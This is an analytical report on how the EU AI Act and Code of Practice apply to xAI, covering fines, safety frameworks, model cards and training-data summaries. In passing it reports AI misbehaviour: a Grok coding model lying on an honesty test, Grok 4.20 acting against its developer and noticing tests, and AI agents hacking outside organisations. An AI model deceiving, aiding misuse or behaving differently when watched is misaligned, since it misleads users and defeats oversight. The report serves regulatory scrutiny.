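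When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider whether that person has shared ownership, staff or resources with a provider, or has had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the provider can object to an expert who lacks the required independence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began.

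### Corrective measures

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also tell a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission may demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It needs no evaluation before demanding steps to comply with Article 53, which contains the documentation, copyright and summary duties. The Commission can therefore issue an order to xAI in fewer steps on the subjects where xAI declined the Code.

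If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter without issuing an order on safety. Article 93 provides no equivalent for copyright or transparency, but a provider can still fix those problems while it is talking to the AI Office.

These steps usually come in the order described here, but in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A model that helped people attack hospitals might pose such a risk, but a copyright policy that was late or lacked detail would be very unlikely to.

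### Fines

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to comply with a request for information, giving misleading answers, ignoring a corrective measure or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is the same in every case, so a misleading answer about a copyright policy could in theory bring as large a fine as having no policy.

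The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million |
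| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

An actual fine may be far lower. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. Before deciding, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider may see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, but normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it hires may see the rest of the file. If fined, the provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

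#### How Code commitments affect the amount

Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. The Commission's guidelines describe them as a possible mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, and refer to commitments that the provider has "implemented". xAI could therefore hope for a lower fine on a safety matter if it had carried out the chapter in good faith and still fallen short. If it had signed a commitment and ignored it, it could expect little credit, and the Commission might even count that against it.

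It is unclear whether good conduct on safety could reduce a fine for a copyright failure. Article 101 does not rule this out, but the guidelines treat the Code's benefits as specific to each chapter. A company that had declined the Copyright chapter would also struggle to argue that its safety work made a copyright infringement less serious.

#### Whose turnover counts

The maximum fine for xAI depends heavily on whether the Commission counts only the turnover of the company that develops Grok or that of the whole SpaceX group. For example, a hypothetical subsidiary with a turnover of €1 billion in a group with €10 billion could face a maximum of €30 million if only its own turnover counted, and €300 million if the group's did.

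The law does not settle whose turnover counts towards a fine. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", and the provider in xAI's EU filings is a single company, SpacexAI LLC. Article 99, which sets fines for other breaches of the Act, instead uses "undertaking" (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XII*), which in EU competition law can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. xAI could argue that the legislators deliberately avoided the wider term for model providers.

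The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, however, treats the limit as 3 percent of worldwide group turnover. The rule's purpose also supports this reading, because fines have to be dissuasive and a large group could otherwise limit its exposure by placing its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. The group reading seems more likely to prevail, but nobody will know until the Commission fines a provider that belongs to a larger group and the Court reviews the decision.

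Timing could also affect the fine. One imposed before the end of 2026 would depend on turnover in 2025, before xAI belonged to SpaceX, while one imposed in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026.

SpaceX tells investors that xAI's regulatory troubles could affect it. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX's stock market filing lists the AI Act among the risks facing xAI. SpaceX also warns in the filing that inquiries into sexualised images made with its AI products could lead to a loss of access to some markets, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The Star found it unclear whether such a ban could apply to all of SpaceX or only to xAI. Companies list such risks as a precaution, so the filing is poor evidence of how the Commission would calculate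 a fine.

### The AI Office and the Grok chatbot

Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has also supervised some finished AI systems, separately from the models inside them. This covers systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Grok chatbot appears to fit the first description, and Grok's integration into X appears to fit the second.

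A draft regulation of 12 October 2026 on the procedure for this supervision would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The draft does not affect whether xAI has proved compliance for the Grok models under Articles 53 and 55, but the same office may question xAI about both. The amendments also use the word "undertaking" for corporate groups, which Article 101 still does not.

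### The first requests, August 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they secure their models and physical infrastructure against model theft by people or an AI system. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

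The Commission sent questions about copyright to a much larger group of more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the training-content template or had not answered informal questions about copyright compliance.

If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to reply, according to Euractiv. Article 101 does not appear to require a second request, so the Commission seems to have chosen to be patient, in keeping with the "staged" approach it promised in its guidelines.

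Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them and got no immediate answer. Euractiv did not mention xAI.

xAI develops some of the most advanced models, which makes it a plausible recipient of the security questions. But Virkkunen also said that the request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them in the preceding months, and xAI may have been one of those. As for copyright, xAI had published its summary for Grok 4.5 in July, so it was less likely to be on the list for a missing template. It could still have been there because of another model, or because it had left informal questions unanswered. Whether it received either set of questions is not publicly known.

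In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

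Both companies signed the whole Code, so a full signature does not spare a provider from questions when something goes wrong. This is consistent with the Commission's warning that companies outside the Code may face more requests, since both inquiries were about particular incidents. Because the August recipients have not been named, the public cannot tell whether xAI's partial signature has brought it extra scrutiny.

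Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to verify those claims. The objection applies to xAI because the AI Office relies at first on the company's own account, both when xAI reports under the safety chapter and when it explains its alternative measures on copyright.

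## What the safety and security chapter requires of xAI and what xAI has published

By signing the Safety and Security chapter, xAI took on ten commitments, which mostly require it to write documents for the AI Office and only occasionally for the public. Since August 2025 it has published model cards, which report on individual Grok models, and three versions of a safety framework. The latest version follows the chapter closely but omits the two numerical limits in the earlier versions, so outsiders can no longer check a Grok model against xAI's own standard.

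### A framework covering four risks

The first commitment is to write a framework for managing systemic risks. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to explain when it will test a model during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards each level of risk calls for, and who is responsible. The signatory must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached.

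The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It must review the framework at least once a year and include a version number and changelog with each update.

The second commitment is to identify the systemic risks that a model poses. Every signatory must assess four:

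- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes it easier to attack people with such weapons, or to cause an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

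Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter lists examples to consider, including threats to privacy and democratic processes, hateful content, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made or shared without consent. These count only if they meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires them to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

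### Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

The third commitment requires the company to analyse each risk by testing the model, gathering outside evidence such as records of past incidents, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its likelihood and severity. The company must also keep monitoring the model after release. In most cases, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings.

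The fourth commitment governs the decision to release a model. For each of the four named risks, the company defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a lower cyber tier might include models that help novices exploit known software flaws, and a higher tier might include models that find and combine new flaws unaided. The company might release a model in the lower tier with ordinary safeguards, but release one in the higher tier only to vetted users.

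The company must allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, and it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall it.

The fifth commitment requires filters, refusal training and similar safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The sixth requires the company to protect the model from theft and name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

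### Reports to the regulator and the public

The seventh commitment requires the company to write a model report. The company must describe the model and how it was trained, justify accepting the risks, and give all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later.

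The eighth commitment requires the company to make someone responsible for overseeing the management of systemic risks, someone responsible for each risk, and others responsible for monitoring and checking the work. The company may, for example, assign the monitoring to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products. It must give these people enough money, staff and computing power, and it must not punish workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

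The ninth commitment is to report serious incidents, and the tenth is to keep records and publish some summaries. The table shows who receives what.

| What a signatory provides | Recipient | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full framework | AI Office | Within 5 business days of approval |
| Full model report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market |
| First report on a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Within 2 days |
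| First report on a serious cybersecurity breach | The same | Within 5 days |
| First report on a death | The same | Within 10 days |
| First report on serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | The same | Within 15 days |
| Detailed records of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards | AI Office | On request, for at least 10 years after release |
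| Summaries of the framework and model reports | The public | If needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |

The deadlines for incidents run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

xAI therefore accepted a good deal of disclosure when it signed, including a description of each model's training method and data, even though it had rejected the Transparency chapter. Almost all of this goes to the regulator. The duty to publish summaries is conditional, and a company may remove sensitive commercial information from them. It need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.

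### Three versions of xAI's framework

xAI published the first version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), on 20 August 2025, three weeks after it announced that it would sign. It covers two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The second, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dates from 30 December 2025 and differs little. xAI wrote it to comply with a Californian law on frontier AI, separate from the training-data law it was suing over, and does not mention the EU Code in it.

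The third version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026. It cites the Code, adopts its four risks and repeats several of its provisions almost word for word. Grok 4.5 reached the EU market on 14 July, two weeks later, which is the shortest interval the chapter allows between approving a framework and releasing a model. xAI very probably wrote this version with its EU commitments in mind.

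| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | The same | The chapter's four risks |
| Share of restricted biology and chemistry queries the model may answer | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No figure published |
| Dishonesty on a test called MASK | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No figure published |
| View of cyber risk | xAI's models are less able than a human professional | The same | Frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help |
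| Attackers that security should stop | Non-state actors | Non-state actors | Also insiders and state-sponsored actors |

xAI's stated security aim now goes beyond the chapter's minimum because it includes state-sponsored attackers. Other parts of the new text are looser than the chapter. The chapter requires a full risk assessment before each model goes on the market, although a company may reuse earlier work that is still valid. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year, but it also says it evaluates models before public release, which narrows the gap.

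When a risk is unacceptable, the chapter requires a signatory to withhold, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. xAI also promises to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but if they are not, it says only that it "may" limit features, add controls for certain users or assess the model again.

The public text also has no changelog and no forecast of when future models will reach higher risk tiers. The AI Office may have a fuller version that includes both.

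### The missing thresholds

Thresholds are the easiest part of the chapter to compare with xAI's public record, because xAI used to publish two.

xAI developed the biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. MASK is a test of honesty. Testers put a model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, ask it separately what it believes, and count how often the two answers conflict. Under the 2025 frameworks, xAI could release a model that lied in up to half of these cases.

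Neither limit counts as a tier under the chapter, because tiers must be based on what a model can do, and both limits measure how it behaves. A model could become much better at designing pathogens and still stay within both limits as long as it refused to help. xAI also set no limit for cyberattacks.

The most detailed early criticism, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, appeared on the forum LessWrong and then on Substack. It argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers never intended. That slightly overstates the point, since the chapter itself lists deception as a possible source of loss of control. But a model that answers questions honestly might still evade oversight while working on its own, and MASK would not detect that. The post also said that xAI had not replied.

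xAI exceeded its own limit almost immediately. A week after publishing the first framework, it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

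These reasons may have some merit, but the framework did not provide for an exception on those grounds. The second is also a weak argument about loss of control, because a coding agent acts on its own more than a chatbot does. The chapter would require a company to apply its acceptance criteria before release, but it applied to Grok Code Fast 1 only if that model carried systemic risk, which is not publicly known.

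The later scores are lower but hard to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 43 percent for Grok 4 and 27 percent for Grok 4.20. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6. Between the two cards, xAI changed the scoring so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The correction is reasonable, but it means nobody outside the company can tell how much more honest the models have become.

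In the same card, SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 falls below its framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. It cites its June 2026 framework, but the published version contains no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on a test of practical virology. In April, xAI gave a human baseline of 22 percent for the same test, so the threshold is apparently well above that baseline.

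xAI may have good reasons to keep some thresholds confidential, and the AI Office may have them. But publication is evidently possible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on risk tiers for each of the four risks.

### How the model cards cover the four risks

xAI published its first model card, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), on 20 August 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed on 19 September, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on 17 November, and the Grok 4.20 card on 7 April 2026. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July and the Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August, in each case the day the model reached the EU market.

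xAI reports most fully on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. It tests what the model can do without safeguards and, separately, how often it refuses harmful requests with them.

SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous query in its two internal test sets, one for biology and one for chemistry. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 percent of the biology queries and 96.7 percent of the chemistry queries. Both models would probably have met the old limit of 1 in 20, but the company doesn't say whether it used these queries for that limit.

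On cyberattacks, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities and build working exploits for them. On another test, with its normal safeguards, it complied with 6.9 percent of harmful or dual-use requests. xAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model and says they confirmed xAI's findings on cyber capabilities. xAI does not name the evaluators, so readers cannot check this claim or judge how independent they were.

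#### Harmful manipulation

The only manipulation test in these recent cards is the one xAI ran on Grok 4.20. In a game called MakeMeSay, the model tries to get another AI model to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without using the word first. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against a small, older Grok model, down from 13 percent for Grok 4.

xAI called the game "particularly simple" and concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. Failing an easy test is some evidence of low ability. But the chapter is concerned with distorting the beliefs of large populations, and tricking a chatbot into saying a word is a poor measure of that.

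The clearest gap between the signed chapter and xAI's public record is on harmful manipulation. xAI named it as one of its four main risks in June 2026. Its framework has a subsection on how it addresses each of the other three risks but none on manipulation, and the Grok 4.6 card contains no manipulation test.

#### Loss of control

xAI published more about loss of control in April than it did in August. For the xAI card on Grok 4.20, an automated tool placed the model in scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model acted against xAI's interests in 4 percent of the relevant scenarios, compared with 12 percent for Grok 4. It became easier to misuse in one respect: when the instructions set by an operator encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32 percent of the time, twice the rate of Grok 4. In 9 percent of cases it remarked that it might be in a test, which matters because a model that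 recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

The Grok 4.6 card has no such audit. Its "Behaviors" section covers only honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

Yet the SpaceXAI card also describes an experiment directly relevant to loss of control, which the chapter describes as including models that autonomously improve AI models. xAI asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up its own operation. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and submitted seven, three of which xAI now uses. In the card, xAI presents the result as an achievement and does not assess what it means for control.

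### What a model card leaves out

A public model card may be much less detailed than the report that the AI Office receives. SpaceXAI writes that the Grok 4.6 card is primarily meant to detail the model's capabilities. About 21 pages cover capabilities such as coding, office work and engineering, and 11 cover safety. Five days after release, xAI corrected several results, including those for honesty and self-harm, and listed the changes at the front of the card.

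The chapter asks for a public summary that describes, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security measures. The card probably contains much of this. It has no section on protecting the model from theft, but the framework does.

The public cannot see xAI's full model reports, its risk tiers if it has defined them, its estimates of how likely and severe each harm is, or any incident reports. The public also does not know whether xAI has filed these documents on time. xAI's public record is incomplete on manipulation and loss of control, but this does not show that xAI has broken its commitments, since the missing tests may be in the confidential reports.

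### The antisemitic posts and the release of Grok 4

On 8 July 2025, about three weeks before xAI chose to sign only the safety and security chapter, the Grok account on X posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI removed posts and apologised. It blamed a change to the code around the chatbot, not the underlying model, and said it had removed the faulty code.

The chapter did not apply to that episode because it took place before xAI signed and before model providers' duties began. A similar episode today would be a borderline case. Hateful content is among the chapter's examples, but a model needs no advanced capabilities to produce it, so it might not count as a systemic risk. The chapter also covers models rather than chatbots. But signatories must consider the software into which a model will foreseeably be built, monitor the model in their own products, and give the AI Office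 its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. xAI could therefore be required to watch for this kind of fault.

xAI launched Grok 4 in the same week without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called such reports an industry standard and contrasted the omission with Musk's warnings about AI. xAI published the missing card about six weeks after the launch.

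That release did not breach the chapter either, and Grok 4 is still in its grace period. xAI would have to send the AI Office a report on a new model by the time it reached the market. But the chapter requires a public summary only in some cases, so xAI could conceivably repeat the omission that drew criticism in 2025 and still keep its commitments.

### The sexualised images and the Digital Services Act

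Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok on X to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Commission responded in January by opening a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which does not itself establish that X broke the law. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before bringing Grok's functions to users in the EU.

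The investigation concerns X's duties as a platform, but the chapter could apply to the same events in two ways.

First, a signatory must identify risks, and the examples it must consider include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. xAI could argue that these are not a systemic risk because much weaker image generators can also produce them. However, the images did spread at scale, which is another part of the definition of systemic risk.

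It is also unclear which model the chapter would cover. xAI says that Grok 4.20 produces only text and calls a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make images. There is no public information on whether the model behind that tool carries systemic risk. But the chapter treats access to other AI models as a possible source of risk, so xAI would still have to consider what Grok does through Grok Imagine.

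The chapter's incident-reporting requirement applies more directly. It sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to someone's mental health and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and it is not limited to the four named risks. If a Grok model with systemic risk contributed to such harm, even indirectly, xAI would have had to report it. The case that xAI had to report is weaker if the model was old enough to have the same grace period as Grok 4. It is not publicly known whether xAI filed a report.

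The newer model cards give little evidence about whether this could happen again. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 complied with none of the child-safety test requests that it should have refused, but that model writes text. When Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 were released, xAI had not yet added either to X or its consumer apps, although it planned to. The chapter calls for an updated model report when the way a model is used changes materially, so adding Grok 4.6 to X could require xAI to reassess the risks.

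### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by outside reviewers, gave xAI a failing grade in July 2026 and ranked it seventh. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, which may influence its assessments, but it had earlier ranked xAI fourth.

The grade covers a company's safety practices as a whole, not just its framework. It may also rest mostly on older documents, because the index came out within weeks of the June framework. The Future of Life Institute's earlier *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares xAI's August 2025 framework with the chapter's rules on identifying risks.

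Whether a company signed the Code was evidently a poor guide to how the reviewers would rate it in the 2026 index. Mistral signed the entire Code and came last, while Meta signed none of it and rose from sixth place to fourth.

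## Technical documentation and training-data summaries without the transparency chapter

xAI must document its models for the authorities, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of its training data, just as it would if it had signed the Transparency chapter. The documentation is mostly confidential, so the public can judge xAI mainly by its model cards and by the summaries it has published for two models since July 2026. Researchers give those summaries middling grades, close to the ones they give the large companies that signed the whole Code.

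### What the Act requires

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to document their models for the authorities, and Article 53(1)(b) requires them to do so for companies that build on the models. Both provisions, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, also require providers to keep the documents up to date.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation for the authorities, and Annex XII sets the minimum for developers. The table compares both with the public model card for Grok 4.5.

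| Subject | Authorities (Annex XI) | Developers (Annex XII) | Grok 4.5 model card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended tasks and acceptable use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release and distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use with outside hardware and software | No | Yes | Partly |
| Training data | In detail | Type, origin and curation | One sentence |
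| Training compute, training time and energy use | Yes | No | No |
| Test methods and results | Yes | No | Yes, at length |

Prighter's *Annex XI* says the details required under that annex depend on the model's size and risk profile, so a frontier developer has more to write than a small one. The annexes differ most on training data. SpringLex's *Annex 11* lists what the authorities can ask to see, including the number of data points, how the company obtained and selected them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists much less about training data.

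xAI has in fact accepted the Code's approach to part of this documentation. Annex XI has a further section for models with systemic risk, which covers evaluation strategies and their results. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves that section to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, which xAI signed. xAI therefore needs alternative means only for the general part of Annex XI and for the information it gives developers.

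### What the chapter adds, and whether it could harm innovation

The Transparency chapter contains three measures. The first covers compiling the documentation, which signatories can do on a ready-made form. The second covers providing it, and the third requires signatories to keep their records accurate and protect them from tampering.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or developers. Signatories give developers their items without being asked, but the authorities have to request theirs. Signatories have 14 days to answer developers unless they have a legitimate reason for delay, and the transparency chapter recommends but does not require publishing the documentation, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes.

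This makes it hard to see how the chapter could be "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as xAI put it. Nearly everything on the form comes from the annexes, which bind xAI whether or not it signs the chapter. The chapter adds a format, a reply deadline, ten years of storage and some quality control. A company that trains models on tens of thousands of processors can presumably afford the extra paperwork.

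xAI could reply that it releases new versions every few weeks and would have to revise the form each time. But the Act itself requires providers to keep the documentation current. It could also object to revealing how many parameters Grok has or where its data came from, which is a more serious commercial concern. That objection is to the annexes, though, and refusing the chapter does nothing about it.

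The companies that did sign the chapter have evidently kept releasing models, which also counts against the claim. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a scoreboard kept by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, lists more than 40 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that either have a training-data summary or, in the lab's view, need one. The duty to publish a summary currently applies only to models released since August 2025. Nobody knows how many models those companies would have released without signing.

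### What developers who build on Grok receive

xAI's main public document for developers is the model card. The Grok 4.5 card, revised on 20 July 2026, is quite informative about what the model can do. SpaceXAI reports results on eleven coding tests, alongside scores for rival models, some of which beat Grok. It lists the ways to reach the model, such as its own programming interface, the coding tool Cursor and several outside services. It also promises never to switch users silently to another model, which matters to anyone who has tested a product on Grok 4.5 in particular.

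xAI states in the card that it does not intend Grok 4.5 to make high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, law and finance without human oversight and checks by experts. A company in a regulated field would need this warning.

The card gives little detail about how xAI built Grok 4.5. It states that xAI pretrained the model on public data, internally generated data and data it had the rights to use, with a cut-off of January 2026, and then trained it further with human and synthetic feedback. A hospital software company could not learn from the card whether the training data included much European clinical text. xAI may give customers more information privately, and neither the Act nor the Code requires it to publish what it gives them.

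It is not publicly known whether xAI has a full Annex XI file for Grok 4.5, whether the AI Office has asked for it, or how quickly xAI answers developers' questions. xAI has not published a comparison of its own documentation with the form it declined to use.

### The training-content summary

xAI's choice of chapters made no difference to the public summary of training content, which the Code does not cover. The template is mandatory for every provider, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* emphasises, and the AI Office published it on 24 July 2025, a week before xAI announced its decision on the Code.

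The six-page template begins with the provider, the model and the rough size of the training data, then covers the data sources, and ends with opt-outs and illegal content. According to Pinsent Masons, the summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. To protect trade secrets, providers have to name private datasets obtained from third parties only if these are already publicly known. For websites they crawled themselves, providers have to give domain names, and large providers have to list the top 10 percent by volume of content.

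The training-data summary is meant to help people enforce their rights. A newspaper that found its domain listed there could look into whether the company had respected its opt-out.

### xAI's summary for Grok 4.5

xAI dated its summary for Grok 4.5 8 July 2026, six days before the model reached the EU market. It appears to be the company's first. Maynard, who collects these documents in a dataset, calls it that in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

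xAI ticked the largest size band for every kind of data:

- more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or part of one
- more than 1 billion images
- more than 1 million hours of audio
- more than 1 million hours of video.

Readers can learn little about a frontier model from the bands. In the 11 summaries that Maynard compared, six models were in the top band for text, including SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters. The top band has no upper limit, so xAI could have used 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

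The answers about sources are more useful, though xAI answered yes to every category. xAI trained Grok 4.5 on public datasets, licensed text and images, other private data, web pages, user data and synthetic data made by AI models. In Maynard's comparison, Meta and OpenAI also reported using all of these. The Swiss AI Initiative used only public datasets for its model Apertus, and Bria AI used only licensed images for one of its models.

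SpaceXAI named its crawler, "xAI Web Crawler", and reported that it collected web pages from January 2024 to June 2026. It was supposed to list the most relevant domain names but instead gave types of website, such as patent databases, government resources and document-sharing platforms. For public datasets, it also gave no names and wrote that its main source was publicly available material from the internet.

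xAI fought in California to keep these details secret. The researchers Warso and Keller doubt that there is much to protect. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), they suggest that the big developers train on roughly the same public data and that their lists of domains would be almost identical. This is a guess that nobody can check until the companies publish their lists.

xAI confirmed that it trains on conversations with Grok, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It also ticked yes for data from its other products but described only Grok. The summary mentions social media posts without naming X. xAI made synthetic data with its own models, "including Grok". It screened out possibly illegal material with filters, keyword rules and classifiers.

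xAI ticked no when asked whether it had signed the Code "that includes commitments to respect reservations of rights", meaning opt-outs from data mining. The answer is correct, because those commitments are in the Copyright chapter, which xAI did not sign, but it is easy to misread. Maynard takes it to mean that xAI has not signed the Code at all and describes xAI as the first non-signatory in the dataset. But the dataset already included Meta, Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, none of which is on the Commission's list of signatories.

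Orr (2026) argues more broadly in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete list of sources would not explain why a company chose them or how its crawler decides which pages to collect first. xAI writes only that its crawler discovers, scans and rescans public pages. Orr is right that this leaves out important choices, but the domain list alone would help a photographer who wants to know whether xAI copied a particular website.

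### The August version and the voice model

xAI updated the summary on 12 August 2026 to cover Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI expanded several answers, and the table shows the main differences.

| Subject | July version | August version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social media | Unnamed | X, for text, images, audio and video |
| Coding data | Source code | Also anonymised data on how people work in Cursor, for Grok 4.6 |
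| Other public datasets | Blank | Public repositories, online platforms and specialised websites |
| Private data from third parties | Many "domains and contexts" | Also licensed visual content, creators' own content and custom datasets |
| Crawled websites | Types of site, including patent and technical databases | Adds content-sharing services such as X; omits patent and technical databases |
| Models that made synthetic data | xAI's own, "including Grok" | Names Grok 4.3 and gives purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety |
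| Data made by people | By xAI and third parties | Also mentions employees and tutors |

xAI also wrote more about opt-outs and pirate sites, which belong to its copyright policy. It removed photographs from its examples of training images without explaining why. The new version has no list of changes, so readers have to compare the two documents line by line.

According to the model card, xAI used anonymised Cursor data to train Grok 4.5 itself. The July summary does not mention this, and the August one refers to such data only in connection with Grok 4.6. xAI might have counted it among "content produced by third parties" in July, but a reader could not have guessed that. Since the summary has to cover all stages of training, the July version looks incomplete on this point.

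Between the two versions, xAI published a summary for a speech model, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, which reached the EU market on 29 July. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) lists four public datasets: Common Voice, LibriSpeech, VoxPopuli and Fleurs. VoxPopuli consists of recordings of European Parliament events from 2009 to 2020. xAI also trained the model on conversations with users, but not on commercially licensed data or data from its other products.

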